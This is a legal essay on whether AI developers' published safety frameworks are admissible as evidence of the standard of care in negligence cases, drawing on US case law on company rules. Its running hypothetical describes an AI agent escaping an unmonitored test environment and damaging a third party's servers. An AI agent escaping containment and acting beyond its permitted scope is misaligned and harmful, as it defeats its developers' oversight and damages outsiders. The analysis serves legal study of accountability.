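# AI developers' own safety policies as evidence of the standard of care

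## Background on negligence and AI safety frameworks

Negligence is the legal wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when one has a duty to take it. People who sue over accidents usually sue for negligence, whatever the industry. Since 2023, a number of companies that build large AI models have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a developer will apply if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. If one of these companies breaks its own framework and somebody suffers a loss, that person's lawyer will want to show the jury the commitment the company broke. Tort and evidence rules much older than AI determine whether the judge allows this and how much the commitment proves.

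### Negligence and the standard of care

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm. California judges give jurors a shorter list, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024): the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing it. The list omits duty because duty is a question of law, which the judge decides. California courts start from the rule that everyone owes ordinary care to everyone else, and they make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them.

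One exception that matters for computer accidents is purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to a person or physical damage to property. In a 2019 decision about a gas leak, which the Judicial Council quotes, California's supreme court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against such losses. A shop that loses a day's sales because a network went down may therefore have no negligence claim, however careless the defendant was.

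Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires. The standard is objective, so it does not depend on the defendant's own beliefs. The law firm Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care* reproduces the California jury instruction, under which a person is negligent if they do something "a reasonably careful person" would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. A developer that sincerely thought a test was safe is therefore still negligent if a reasonably careful developer would have known better. The objective standard also causes most of the trouble with internal rules, because a very cautious developer that breaks its own extravagant rule is not negligent if a reasonably careful developer would never have had that rule.

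For most activities, the law is no more precise than this. Where no statute supplies a standard, jurors must decide both what happened and "what the unformulated standard is of reasonable conduct", according to a passage in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*. So jurors who have never seen an AI laboratory have to decide how a careful one behaves. The defendant's own statement on the subject may be the most concrete evidence they receive.

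Judge Learned Hand put some structure into the test in the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call over the nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept her afloat. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* of the accident, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution when

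*B* < *P* × *L*

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the loss, discounted by its likelihood. (Strictly, the right-hand side should count only the part of the expected loss that the precaution would have removed.) Hand put no numbers in. What the formula did for him was to explain why no general rule about absent attendants was possible, since *P* and *L* rise when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded.

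Industry custom, what firms in a trade ordinarily do, is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held two tugs liable for barges lost in a gale because their radios were not working and they missed the weather reports, even though only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. He wrote that a whole trade may lag behind and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". The same rule appears in modern jury instructions. Under a New Mexico instruction published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs or standards "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive."

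*Operational Agency* (2026) applies *The T.J. Hooper* to AI, arguing that just as the availability of radio receivers obliged tug owners to attend to the weather reports, the availability of safety logs and risk assessments obliges developers to act on them. The parallel is loose, however. Hand had evidence that a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, that four other tows had put in to shelter after a milder forecast, and that one of the two masters would have done the same had he heard the later forecast. A log full of ambiguous events gives a less clear warning than a storm forecast, so the plaintiff would still have to show what a careful developer would have done after reading it.

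### What a jury may hear

Evidence helps someone apply a legal standard, which is the test that decides the case. A document can be very good evidence of reasonable care without defining it. Either way, the document must first be admissible, meaning that the judge must allow whoever decides the facts to consider it.

Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, cited here as amended to December 2024. State courts have their own rules, many of them close copies. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A developer's written safety rule will usually meet that low bar. Under Rule 403, the judge may still exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues or misleading the jury "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. For example, jurors may conclude that a company was careless because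 it broke its own rule, without asking what a reasonably careful company would have done. But because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, Rule 403 favors admitting the evidence.

A judge can also admit a framework for one purpose but not another. If a party asks in time, Rule 105 then requires the judge to give a limiting instruction, which tells jurors the one purpose for which they may use the evidence. For example, a judge might tell jurors to consider the framework in deciding whether monitoring was possible, but to ignore it in deciding whether the lack of monitoring was careless. It is uncertain how well jurors can follow such an instruction.

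The rule against hearsay keeps out many statements made outside the courtroom, but it generally does not protect a company from its own statements when an opponent offers them against it. If the plaintiff reads out one sentence of a framework, Rule 106 allows the developer to insist that the jury also hear any other part that should in fairness be heard with it, which could include a disclaimer on the next page.

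The judge rules on duty and admissibility and formulates the standard of care. The jury finds the facts, decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and applies the standard to the defendant's conduct. If reasonable people could not differ on whether the defendant met the standard, the judge can decide that question instead of the jury.

Expert witnesses give jurors the specialist knowledge they need to decide a case. An expert could explain how competent developers contain a dangerous test, or whether a monitor would have caught an escape in time. According to PolicyRisk, the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision (1993) requires federal judges to assess an expert's methods before the jury hears the opinion, and a 2023 rule amendment requires them to find affirmatively that the testimony is reliable. Hand had better evidence than hired opinion, because the masters who took shelter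 had formed their view "in the very circumstances" and acted on it before anybody sued. A safety framework has a little of the same advantage, since it was also written before the accident. But it is weaker evidence because it was not written in the circumstances themselves, and it shows only what a developer promised to do, not what it did.

### What a safety framework contains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI safety frameworks as plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling a developer's most advanced models before and during deployment. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. METR, which evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, sorted their contents into nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and these can be condensed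 to four without much loss.

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for more protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards against severe harm before it deploys a model at either level, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

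Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it try to hack something, so the test itself carries risk.

The frameworks also describe safeguards: security against theft of the model, filters, access controls, and monitoring of what the model does. For the stage when AI can automate research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by its own systems. Governance covers who decides, who checks and what the company makes public. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and provides for outside review of the reports.

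The frameworks resemble Hand's formula in that precautions increase with the danger. But developers also choose their thresholds based on what competitors do and what they can measure, so a framework should not be read as a calculation of reasonable care. The frameworks also differ from one another. By METR's count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve then in existence included deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, nine had capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded frameworks from twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score only 54 percent, about three times the median. Part of the problem was vague wording, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

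The twelve companies METR listed as having published safety frameworks, as of December 2025, were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Several have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a paper from November, cites an October version of Meta's under a new title, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The paper cites 2025 versions for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among other large developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 3, found no published framework at the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

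A plaintiff might reach for other company documents too, and they do different jobs:

| Document | What the developer puts in it | Whose conduct it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, who decides | The developer's |
| Usage policy | What customers may not do with the model | The customers' |
| Model behaviour specification | How the model should act and respond, as in Anthropic's Constitution | The model's |
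| Staff escalation rule | When an employee must alert a superior or an outside authority; often unpublished | The employees' |
| System card | Test results and known risks of one model, usually at release | A report on past work, with few or no promises |

The differences between these documents matter in court. A customer's breach of a usage policy does not show that the developer was careless, though the developer may have promised to enforce the policy. A system card is most useful for showing what the developer knew on a given date. The staff escalation rule is most like the manuals that plaintiffs have long used as evidence against railroads and hospitals.

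A company may also have more than one framework. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for laws such as California's SB 53, and *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the change log for that framework's second version, dated July 24, 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, so a plaintiff must first establish which version was in force on the day of the accident.

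### The running example

A hypothetical developer, D, publishes a safety framework on its website promising that models with high cyber capability "will be tested only in isolated environments under continuous monitoring". D tests an agent built on a model it has rated as having high cyber capability, but someone at D has switched off the monitoring. The agent escapes the test environment and damages servers whose owner has never dealt with D or read the framework. The promise was in force throughout these events. The owner sues D for negligence.

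Harm is easy to prove, since the servers themselves are damaged and the loss is not purely economic. Duty will probably be easy to establish in California too. Causation could be harder. If the agent needed four seconds to get out and a human monitor would have needed ten minutes to react, the broken promise did not cause the harm, and the stranger must find some other fault, perhaps in the agent's isolation. The framework bears on the remaining element, breach. The stranger's lawyer might offer it to prove any of five things.

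The boldest argument is that the framework is itself the standard of care, so a developer that promised monitoring and didn't do it was negligent, and the jury has nothing left to decide about breach. An objective standard leaves little room for this argument, because each company would set its own legal standard, and cautious companies would be held to stricter ones than careless companies. A statute that gave the framework legal force would change the argument.

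More modestly, the lawyer can offer the framework as evidence of what the standard requires. D's engineers understood these models, and before anything went wrong they concluded that a test like this one needed monitoring. Jurors may infer that a reasonably careful developer would have concluded the same. That inference is strong if D promised monitoring because its engineers regarded it as the minimum, and weak if D was aiming well above ordinary care. D can add that such frameworks target catastrophes and that nobody wrote the promise with a stranger's servers in mind.

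The framework may also be relevant to feasibility, which is whether the defendant could have taken the precaution, both technically and at a bearable cost. A company that told the public it would monitor every such test would have difficulty arguing that monitoring was impossible.

D's safety policy is also evidence of what D knew. D singled out high cyber capability as a reason for isolation, so it can hardly claim that an escape was unimaginable. Google DeepMind's framework uses the legal term itself. In a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the company says it sets its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. *Operational Agency* treats it as well established in product liability law that a company's internal documents are admissible to prove knowledge or foreseeability. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's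 position would have expected that kind of harm. Still, jurors deciding breach consider foreseeability on the particular facts, and a general warning about cyber risk only partly shows that this escape from this test was foreseeable.

Last, the lawyer might argue that the promise was a false public statement. This is a different lawsuit, for misrepresentation or under consumer protection law, in which the wrong is misleading people. The server owner would have a weak claim because they never read the framework and so never relied on it. A customer who chose D because of its safety promises would have a stronger claim.

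## A company's own rule is evidence, not the legal standard

A lawyer who tells jurors that D broke its own safety rule may be making any of three claims:

- The rule is the standard of care, so breaking it is negligence.
- The rule is evidence of the standard of care, meaning that it helps jurors work out what a reasonably careful developer would have done.
- Breaking the rule is evidence of carelessness, because someone at D ignored the company's own instructions.

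Many courts treat the two claims about evidence as the same, but they differ. Jurors might accept D's framework as evidence of what careful developers do and still conclude that a careful developer could have done less. In that case, the violation shows only that D did not follow its own framework.

Almost all American courts reject the idea that a company's own rule sets the standard of care, but most accept that the rule can be evidence of that standard. They disagree more about whether a judge should tell jurors that breaking the rule is itself evidence of negligence.

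### The Wal-Mart store manual

The Indiana Supreme Court overturned a $420,000 verdict in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002) because of confusion between these claims. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle in a Wal-Mart's outdoor garden area. Both sides agreed to show the jury a set of employee documents assembled as a "Store Manual", which told staff never to leave a spill unattended, to cordon off the area and to put out safety cones. Witnesses disagreed about whether any of this applied outdoors. The manager of the garden area said it didn't, and a former assistant manager gave conflicting answers. But an employee on the store's safety team testified that she would normally have swept up a puddle like that one. The jury put the damages at $600,000 and reduced them by 30 percent, to $420,000, for Wright's share of the fault.

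The trial judge had given the jury an instruction proposed by Wright's side. Its first paragraph allowed jurors to consider any violation of the manual, along with the other evidence, in deciding whether Wal-Mart was negligent. Its second paragraph told them that violations helped to show the level of care "recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". Wal-Mart challenged only the second paragraph on appeal, and the Indiana Supreme Court found two things wrong with it.

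One was the paragraph's assumption that Wal-Mart's manual recorded what Wal-Mart thought ordinary care required. A company may set itself a stricter rule than that, or have a rule for reasons unrelated to safety. Wal-Mart might have wanted clean floors to attract customers or protect its merchandise from spills.

The other mistake was to suggest that Wal-Mart's opinion mattered. The standard is objective, even if the manual did record the company's view of ordinary care. "This door swings both ways," the court wrote. A company can't defend a failure to use reasonable care by saying it thought it was being careful, and it isn't bound to do better than reasonable care just because it thinks it should.

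The judge had also given the jury several correct definitions of negligence, and an intermediate appeals court thought these were enough to prevent any harm. The supreme court disagreed and ordered a new trial, because the manual had been prominent throughout the first one. During jury selection, Wright's lawyer had asked a prospective juror about breaking the rules in her own workplace handbook, and she agreed that this would fall below what the company felt was reasonable. The lawyer returned to the manual in the opening statement and read parts of it aloud in closing.

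The court did not explain what the manual proves once jurors set aside Wal-Mart's opinion, and it had no need to, since Wal-Mart accepted that the manual was admissible. But the obvious reason to consider a store's rule on spills is that people who run stores know something about spills, which makes the company's opinion relevant after all. The best way to reconcile the two is probably that jurors may use the company's judgment as evidence of what careful stores do, much as they might use an expert's opinion, but must still decide the question for themselves. For D, this means that its engineers' view of monitoring is informative because of what the engineers knew, and that appearing in D's framework gives the view no legal authority.

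### The nursing home's standing order

Wal-Mart could argue that its manual did not apply to the puddle, but the nursing home in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Meyers v Rieck* (2022) had a much more specific rule. Its standing order, a written instruction on how to treat patients in a particular clinical situation, required staff to report to a physician immediately if a patient vomited more than once in 24 hours. Samuel Corrado, a resident with a feeding tube, vomited twice in about 90 minutes. After the second episode, the nurse gave him anti-nausea medicine and waited 20 to 30 minutes before calling a physician. When the nurse couldn't reach one, he told his supervisor and went on his break. Corrado's daughter arrived to find her father struggling to breathe, and he died in hospital.

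When her lawyers learned of the standing order, they asked to add a claim based on its violation. They argued that the standard of care for the home's nurses was to follow the order, whatever it required, but said they weren't treating it like a statute. The Michigan Supreme Court saw "no meaningful distinction" between this argument and saying that the order was the standard. The new claim failed because, either way, the family was suing over the breach of the order itself.

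The lawyers had stressed that the order left the nurse no discretion, but the court considered this irrelevant. D's promise to test "only in isolated environments under continuous monitoring" is just as firm. Firm wording makes it easy to prove that D broke the promise, but it does not turn a company's promise into a legal standard.

The intermediate appeals court had gone further and ruled the order inadmissible for any purpose. The supreme court found this contradictory, because the lower court had treated the order as a medical judgment about how to care for a patient like Corrado, then held that it had no bearing on how nurses should have cared for him. The family's original claims, which included failing to monitor Corrado and failing to notify his physician, did not depend on the order, but the order might help prove them. The supreme court therefore held that such rules can be admissible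 if they pass the usual tests of relevance and prejudice and the judge instructs jurors that they do not set the standard of care. It left open whether this particular order would pass.

The case also shows why a company's rule may not be enough evidence on its own. The court classed the claim as medical malpractice, so the standard was the skill and care that nurses in similar localities ordinarily use. Michigan generally requires expert testimony to establish that standard. A standing order can support the testimony but can't replace it. A court might decide that containing an AI agent is also beyond jurors' common knowledge. The server owner would then need an expert to testify about how careful developers run such tests, and the expert could cite D's framework as one reason for their opinion.

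### From streetcars to limiting instructions

The Michigan court was following the Michigan Supreme Court's 1904 decision in *McKernan v. Detroit Citizens' Street-Railway Co.* A Detroit streetcar hit a horse-drawn fire engine leaving its engine house and severely injured the man riding on the back. Witnesses estimated the streetcar's speed at 8 to 15 miles an hour. The company's own rule limited drivers to 4 miles an hour when passing engine houses. The trial judge held that the rule had no bearing on the case, and the jury found for the company. The supreme court ordered a new trial because of a different error, but agreed that the rule had not added to the company's obligations to the public.

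Justice Hooker explained why in a concurring opinion. He distinguished the claim that breaking the rule was negligence in itself from the claim that the rule was evidence of good railroading. He also quoted a Minnesota decision, *Fonda*, in which Justice Mitchell wrote that nobody can use private rules to "fix the standard of his duty to others". Only statutes and the common law set that standard, and a private rule may require more or less than they do.

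In *Fonda*, the Minnesota court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the company's rules at all, but Hooker thought that a rule might be some evidence of a practice so uniform that the public had come to expect it. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court cited his remark as early support for admitting internal rules in general, which is a generous reading. On Hooker's narrower view, D's framework would help the server owner only as part of the evidence of how developers usually run such tests, and a promise that one developer made and then broke is poor evidence of usual practice.

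Courts took a way to admit company rules without treating them as law from John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence. Wigmore saw that it was difficult to use a rule as evidence without also using it as the legal standard, so he advised admitting the evidence "with an express caution that it is merely evidential". The Florida District Court of Appeal quoted this advice in *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), a case about a boy who fell at school. His parents said that he fell from a tree limb while nobody was watching, and the school said that he fell from a climbing rope. The school's "Rules for Staff" required a supervisor to have every child in view at all times.

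The jury saw the school's staff rules. The parents also asked the judge to tell jurors that a violation of the rules was evidence of negligence, though not conclusive evidence, using wording from Florida's standard instruction on violations of traffic law. The judge refused, the jury found for the school, and the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. It reasoned that a broken rule is evidence of negligence only if jurors first find that the rule represents the standard of care, which they are free not to do. The parents' instruction omitted that step and would have given a school's staff rules the same status as a traffic law.

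Other courts are less strict about this. Connecticut's highest court has called a failure to follow hospital rules evidence of negligence, and the Michigan court quoted that passage with approval. The first paragraph of the Indiana instruction, which no one challenged, also came close to what the Florida parents wanted. The disagreement may not matter much if jurors also hear clearly that the rule is not the legal standard.

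A 1956 survey of case law in *American Law Reports* found that three-quarters of the jurisdictions that had faced the question admitted such rules as evidence. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals relied on that survey in *Garrison v. DC Transit System, Inc* (1964), a case brought by a passenger hurt when a bus stopped suddenly. According to the survey, the reason courts most often gave was that an employer's rule is "some indication of the care required under the circumstances". The survey is old, but the Michigan court's more recent review of medical cases also found overwhelming authority for using a provider's internal rules as evidence, and nearly uniform agreement that they do not set the standard. One of the leading decisions it cited was the Illinois Supreme Court's *Darling* (1965), on hospital regulations.

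A court may admit only part of a manual. The bus company's rule on braking had four parts, some of which were about stopping smoothly. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals held that the part on emergency stops was admissible because the lawsuit was about an emergency stop. The passenger still lost, since the court was not convinced that excluding that part had affected the verdict. The server owner would likewise probably have to connect a particular passage of D's framework to the escape, which would be hard to do with D's policy on biological weapons.

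The same approach applies when a company departs from industry custom. Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, the departure is evidence of negligence but does not require a finding of negligence. A single company's rule is usually weaker evidence than a custom, because a custom shows that many firms found a precaution practical enough to adopt.

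### The safe-harbour argument

In *Meyers*, the court also gave a policy reason for refusing to treat a company's rule as the standard of care: the company could then protect itself by writing a bad rule. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a company's own rule fixes the standard of care for that company.
2. Then the company is careful whenever it follows the rule and negligent whenever it breaks it.
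3. The company writes the rule, so it can choose to write a lax one.
4. A company that writes a lax rule and follows it is therefore not negligent, however dangerous its conduct.
5. But the law does not allow defendants to choose how careful they have to be.
6. So a company's own rule does not fix its standard of care.

The Michigan Supreme Court imagined a standing order that told nurses to wait a day after the second episode of vomiting before contacting a physician. It was reluctant to say that a nurse who obeyed such an order would have taken proper care. It also quoted a federal appeals court's 2007 warning against giving medical providers a "safe harbor from lawsuits" if they follow standing orders to the letter. Step 5 is the principle behind *The T.J. Hooper*. A whole trade can't set its own legal test, so a single company certainly can't. If it could, D might replace continuous monitoring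 with a promise to check the test logs monthly, keep that promise, and avoid liability for an escape between checks.

Most plaintiffs, however, would prefer a one-way version, in which a company that breaks its own strict rule is negligent but can't use its compliance with a lax rule as a defence. Step 2 does not hold in this version, so the safe-harbour argument doesn't apply to it.

Courts need other reasons to reject the one-way version, and the objective standard supplies one. If D and a competitor ran identical tests without monitoring, and both agents escaped and did identical damage, the one-way version would make D automatically negligent because of its promise. The competitor, which had promised nothing, could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, even though it had acted exactly as D did. Hooker objected in 1904 to imposing "discriminating liabilities" on companies for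 their efforts to reduce danger. Courts also fear that companies would respond by abandoning their good rules.

The unequal treatment seems fairer if somebody relied on D's promise, and under a separate doctrine, a voluntary promise sometimes creates a duty when someone relies on it. The server owner had never read the framework, so they can't easily use that doctrine.

### Instructing the jury in D's case

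Suppose that the judge admits D's promise of continuous monitoring as evidence of what reasonable care required. An instruction along these lines would fit the Indiana, Michigan and Florida decisions:

> You have seen a document in which D promised to monitor certain tests continuously. You may consider that promise, with all the other evidence, when you decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done in D's situation. The promise does not itself set the standard of care, because a company may promise more or less than reasonable care requires. Whether D kept or broke its promise does not by itself decide whether D was negligent.

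This one repeats the mistakes in the Indiana instruction:

> D's safety framework shows the level of care that D recognised as reasonable for testing a model with high cyber capability. If D switched off the monitoring, you may treat this as evidence that D failed to use reasonable care.

The improper version assumes that D made the promise because it thought monitoring was the reasonable minimum, but D may have been aiming higher or trying to reassure customers. It also directs jurors to D's opinion instead of the objective standard. Finally, it treats the broken promise as enough to show a lack of care, without requiring jurors to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have kept the monitoring on.

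Lawyers on both sides have reason to word the jury instruction carefully. In Bloomberg Law, the defence lawyers Marissa Ronk and Kaleb Gregory advise companies to argue first for keeping an internal policy out of evidence. If that fails, they recommend asking for an instruction that cannot be read to imply that the policy is the minimum standard of care. A plaintiff can also lose because of a bad instruction. Wright won a jury verdict, then lost it because of a paragraph in the instructions that her own side had proposed.

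The timing of the judge's caution also matters. In Wright's trial, the jury had been hearing about the manual since jury selection, long before the final instructions. D's lawyers would do well to ask for a limiting instruction as soon as the framework comes into evidence, and another at the end of the trial.

### Two views of voluntary AI standards

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, expect courts to treat AI standards much as they have treated older ones. Their definition of "standards" includes technical specifications, government guidance and a company's internal policies. In a sample of 107 cases, they found that compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and that noncompliance was rarely sufficient by itself. Judges mostly wanted to know what a party was using the standard to prove, whether it applied to that defendant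 and that risk, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time.

They predict from this that AI standards will enter negligence cases mainly as evidence. Experts will base their opinions on them, and lawyers will use them to argue about which precautions were feasible. Hurwitz and Lu add that where there are few outside engineering norms, a company's own documented process may be the most concrete standard a court sees. That fits D's case well, because there may be no agreed technical specification for monitoring a cyber-capable agent. Much of the evidence about adequate monitoring would then come from D's framework.

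The survey has weaknesses. Its searches used phrases such as "industry standard", so they were better suited to finding disputes over technical standards than disputes over company manuals. According to the article, ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from an outline and case summaries, and a human author then revised it. At least one error remains in a footnote, which combines the names of two cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana Companies* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*, into a case that appears nowhere else in the article. Even without the survey, the opinions in the Indiana, Michigan and Florida cases support the main conclusion about company rules.

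Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, give voluntary standards more force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which developers are free to ignore. A companion document on generative AI suggests that developers devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts look to industry standards when deciding what care requires, and that *The T.J. Hooper* allows courts to demand a reasonable practice even when it isn't common. They add that frontier developers talk openly about the risks and can afford the precautions. They conclude that a halting plan is part of the accepted standard of practice, and that a developer without one would breach its duty of care and be liable for the resulting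 damage.

Under the ordinary rule, the lack of a halting plan would be evidence of negligence for jurors to weigh, and possibly strong evidence, but it would not settle the question. Hand found the tug owners liable after considering what a radio cost, what it could do and what had happened without one, not because somebody had recommended radios. A court would have to ask similar questions about a halting plan. NIST also lets developers apply its framework as best suits their needs and resources, which makes it hard to read any one suggestion as a legal minimum.

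But an outside recommendation has an advantage over D's own promise. D can tell jurors that its framework was unusually cautious, but it can't make that argument about advice that NIST prepared for the whole industry with input from many groups. Evidence of what other developers do would help in the same way. For halting plans, a plaintiff could point to METR's finding that most published frameworks set conditions for stopping development. The server owner would look for similar evidence that other developers monitor their cyber tests continuously.

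## Courts that exclude rules stricter than the law

An internal rule is stricter than the law if it requires more care than the standard of care does. Suppose reasonable care requires a shop to check its floor every hour, and the shop's manual requires a check every ten minutes. An employee who checks every half hour has violated the manual but has not been careless. In most states, the jury could see the manual, and the judge would explain that it isn't the legal standard. Some courts don't trust jurors to follow that explanation. New York courts exclude an internal rule if it requires more than reasonable care. Virginia courts exclude a company's own rules as evidence of the standard of care even if the rules are no stricter than the law.

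### New York's test

In *Danbois v. New York Cent. R. Co.* (1963), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that a jury could consider a railroad's internal rule. A driver had run into a freight train in the dark and heavy rain while its crew was picking up extra cars, which meant moving back and forth across the highway. The railroad's rule 103 required a crew member to protect a crossing during this work if it had no watchman and no manually operated gates or lights. Nobody had protected this one. The court approved the trial judge's instruction that jurors could treat a violation as negligence only if they found that the rule required no more than reasonable prudence did. A violation of a stricter rule could not help the driver's case.

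So the jury decided whether rule 103 was stricter than the law. The court added that it "may well be" right to exclude a rule if it goes beyond reasonable care "as matter of law", meaning so clearly that jurors have nothing to decide. Later decisions treated this tentative remark as a requirement.

In *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), a convenience store had sold beer and wine coolers to a minor, and one of the minor's friends later crashed a car with Timothy Sherman in it. Sherman's side argued that the store's company manual created a separate duty of care. The New York Court of Appeals rejected this argument in a footnote and wrote that breaking a rule that "transcends reasonable care" is not evidence of negligence. The court did not describe what the manual required.

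The New York Court of Appeals applied its footnote to an opera house in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005). Estelle Gilson had stepped into the aisle after the lights went down to let Donald Taitt, who had Parkinson's disease, reach his seat. He fell onto her, knocking her down four steps into the balcony railing. Under the opera's staff guidelines, ushers were supposed to use flashlights to escort ticket holders when the lights were low. The majority held that the opera house had no duty to escort Taitt, and that the guidelines, which went beyond ordinary care, could not be a basis for liability. Judge G.B. Smith dissented because he thought a jury should decide whether it was reasonable to let an infirm man walk unaided into a dark auditorium.

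In *Branham v Loews Orpheum Cinemas, Inc* (2006), the New York Appellate Division, a lower court, gave the clearest statement that judges must exclude such rules. Lottie Branham tripped over a boy sitting in the aisle during a showing of *Titanic*. She had to prove that the cinema knew or should have known he was there, and the trial judge thought that Loews's policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes helped her. The Appellate Division dismissed her claim, saying that the trial judge should not have relied on the policy because it demanded more than the law did. The New York Court of Appeals affirmed in 2007 because she had too little evidence that Loews knew or should have known about the boy. It did not discuss the policy, so the holding on internal rules is the Appellate Division's alone.

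Justice McGuire, dissenting in the Appellate Division, accepted that the policy could not set Loews's duty but thought it could help show what Loews knew. If Branham was away for eight minutes and staff checked every fifteen, there was a slightly better than even chance that an employee had passed the boy. The majority replied that nobody had shown that staff followed the policy that day, or how long the boy had been there. Even on McGuire's view, a policy supports this inference only if people follow it. D's monitoring was off, so its promise to monitor can't show that D saw its agent escaping.

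A plaintiff can lose a verdict on appeal if the trial court wrongly admits a rule stricter than the law. In *Sebhat v MTA N.Y. City Tr* (2016), a passenger had won $1,507,765 after claiming that the violent movement of a subway train injured her. New York's Appellate Division left the damages in place in case she won again, but it ordered a new trial on liability because the jury had seen parts of the transit authority's internal rules that required more than the common law did. Her expert had made the error worse by reading them aloud. The trial judge had also wrongly allowed questions about the train operator's talks with his lawyer.

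In *Cropper v. Stewart*, another New York case, a cab driver opened his door and threw a cyclist into the path of a bus. The witnesses said the bus hit him almost at once, so the bus driver's failure to stop could not count as negligence. The appeals court held that the jury should not have heard the only evidence that could have supported the verdict against the transit authority, because it rested wholly or partly on the authority's own standards, which were stricter than the law.

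New York's highest court restated in 2016 that a policy that requires more than ordinary care cannot be a basis for liability. The case concerned a fight between spectators after a youth hockey game. According to New York Appellate Digest, the plaintiff argued that the hockey association should have enforced its "Zero-Tolerance policy" and ejected spectators who used obscene language.

Defence lawyers writing in USLAW (2017) call this exclusion a safe harbor for companies whose policies demand more than the common law. It keeps a strict rule away from the jury, but a company does not prove that it was careful by following its own rule. In a case published by Leagle, a subway operator argued that it was not negligent because the gap at a platform was within its own six-inch limit, but the court was not persuaded.

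### Virginia's broader exclusion

Virginia courts can exclude a company's own rules without deciding whether they are stricter than the law. In *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey* (1915), a woman sued after falling from the step of a crowded streetcar. The Supreme Court of Virginia held that the trial judge should not have admitted the company's rules for its employees, because she had not known about them, so they could not have influenced what she did, and because she was suing over a duty that the law imposed. The court also said that a streetcar company couldn't use its rules to prove that it had been careful. She lost on a separate ground as well, since by her own account two men had pushed past her and broken her grip.

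In 1915, the Supreme Court of Virginia believed that most authority favored excluding internal rules. In *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983), it acknowledged that most states allowed them as evidence, but it kept its rule. A highway department truck had stopped behind a road grader on a curve. A pickup driver rounded the curve, could not stop, and swerved into Frederick Nickens's car. At trial, an engineer introduced three pages of the department's guidelines, including a diagram of a work area surrounded by traffic cones. He then testified that the diagram applied to stationary work and that a moving crew like this one didn't need cones. Nickens won $30,000 against both drivers. The court ordered a new trial for the truck driver because the guidelines were inadmissible and might have confused the jury.

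Under *Pullen*, which put the rule in its current form, private rules are inadmissible "either for or against a litigant who is not a party to such rules." Because this covers only non-parties, employees may still be able to use their employer's rules. The court distinguished an earlier case in which an injured railroad worker had used one of the railroad's safety rules against it, because railroad workers must know and obey those rules as part of the job.

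*Godsey* and *Pullen* are still good law, though the Supreme Court of Virginia has narrowed their reach. In *Riverside Hospital, Inc. v. Johnson* (2006), a patient had broken her hip in a hospital hallway, and her estate won $1 million. The jury had heard about the hospital's staff orientation and a nursing school's teaching on preventing falls. The court upheld the admission of this evidence because the materials were not mandatory staff policies like those in *Godsey* and *Pullen*, and because the estate had not offered them as the standard of care, which jurors were to take only from expert witnesses.

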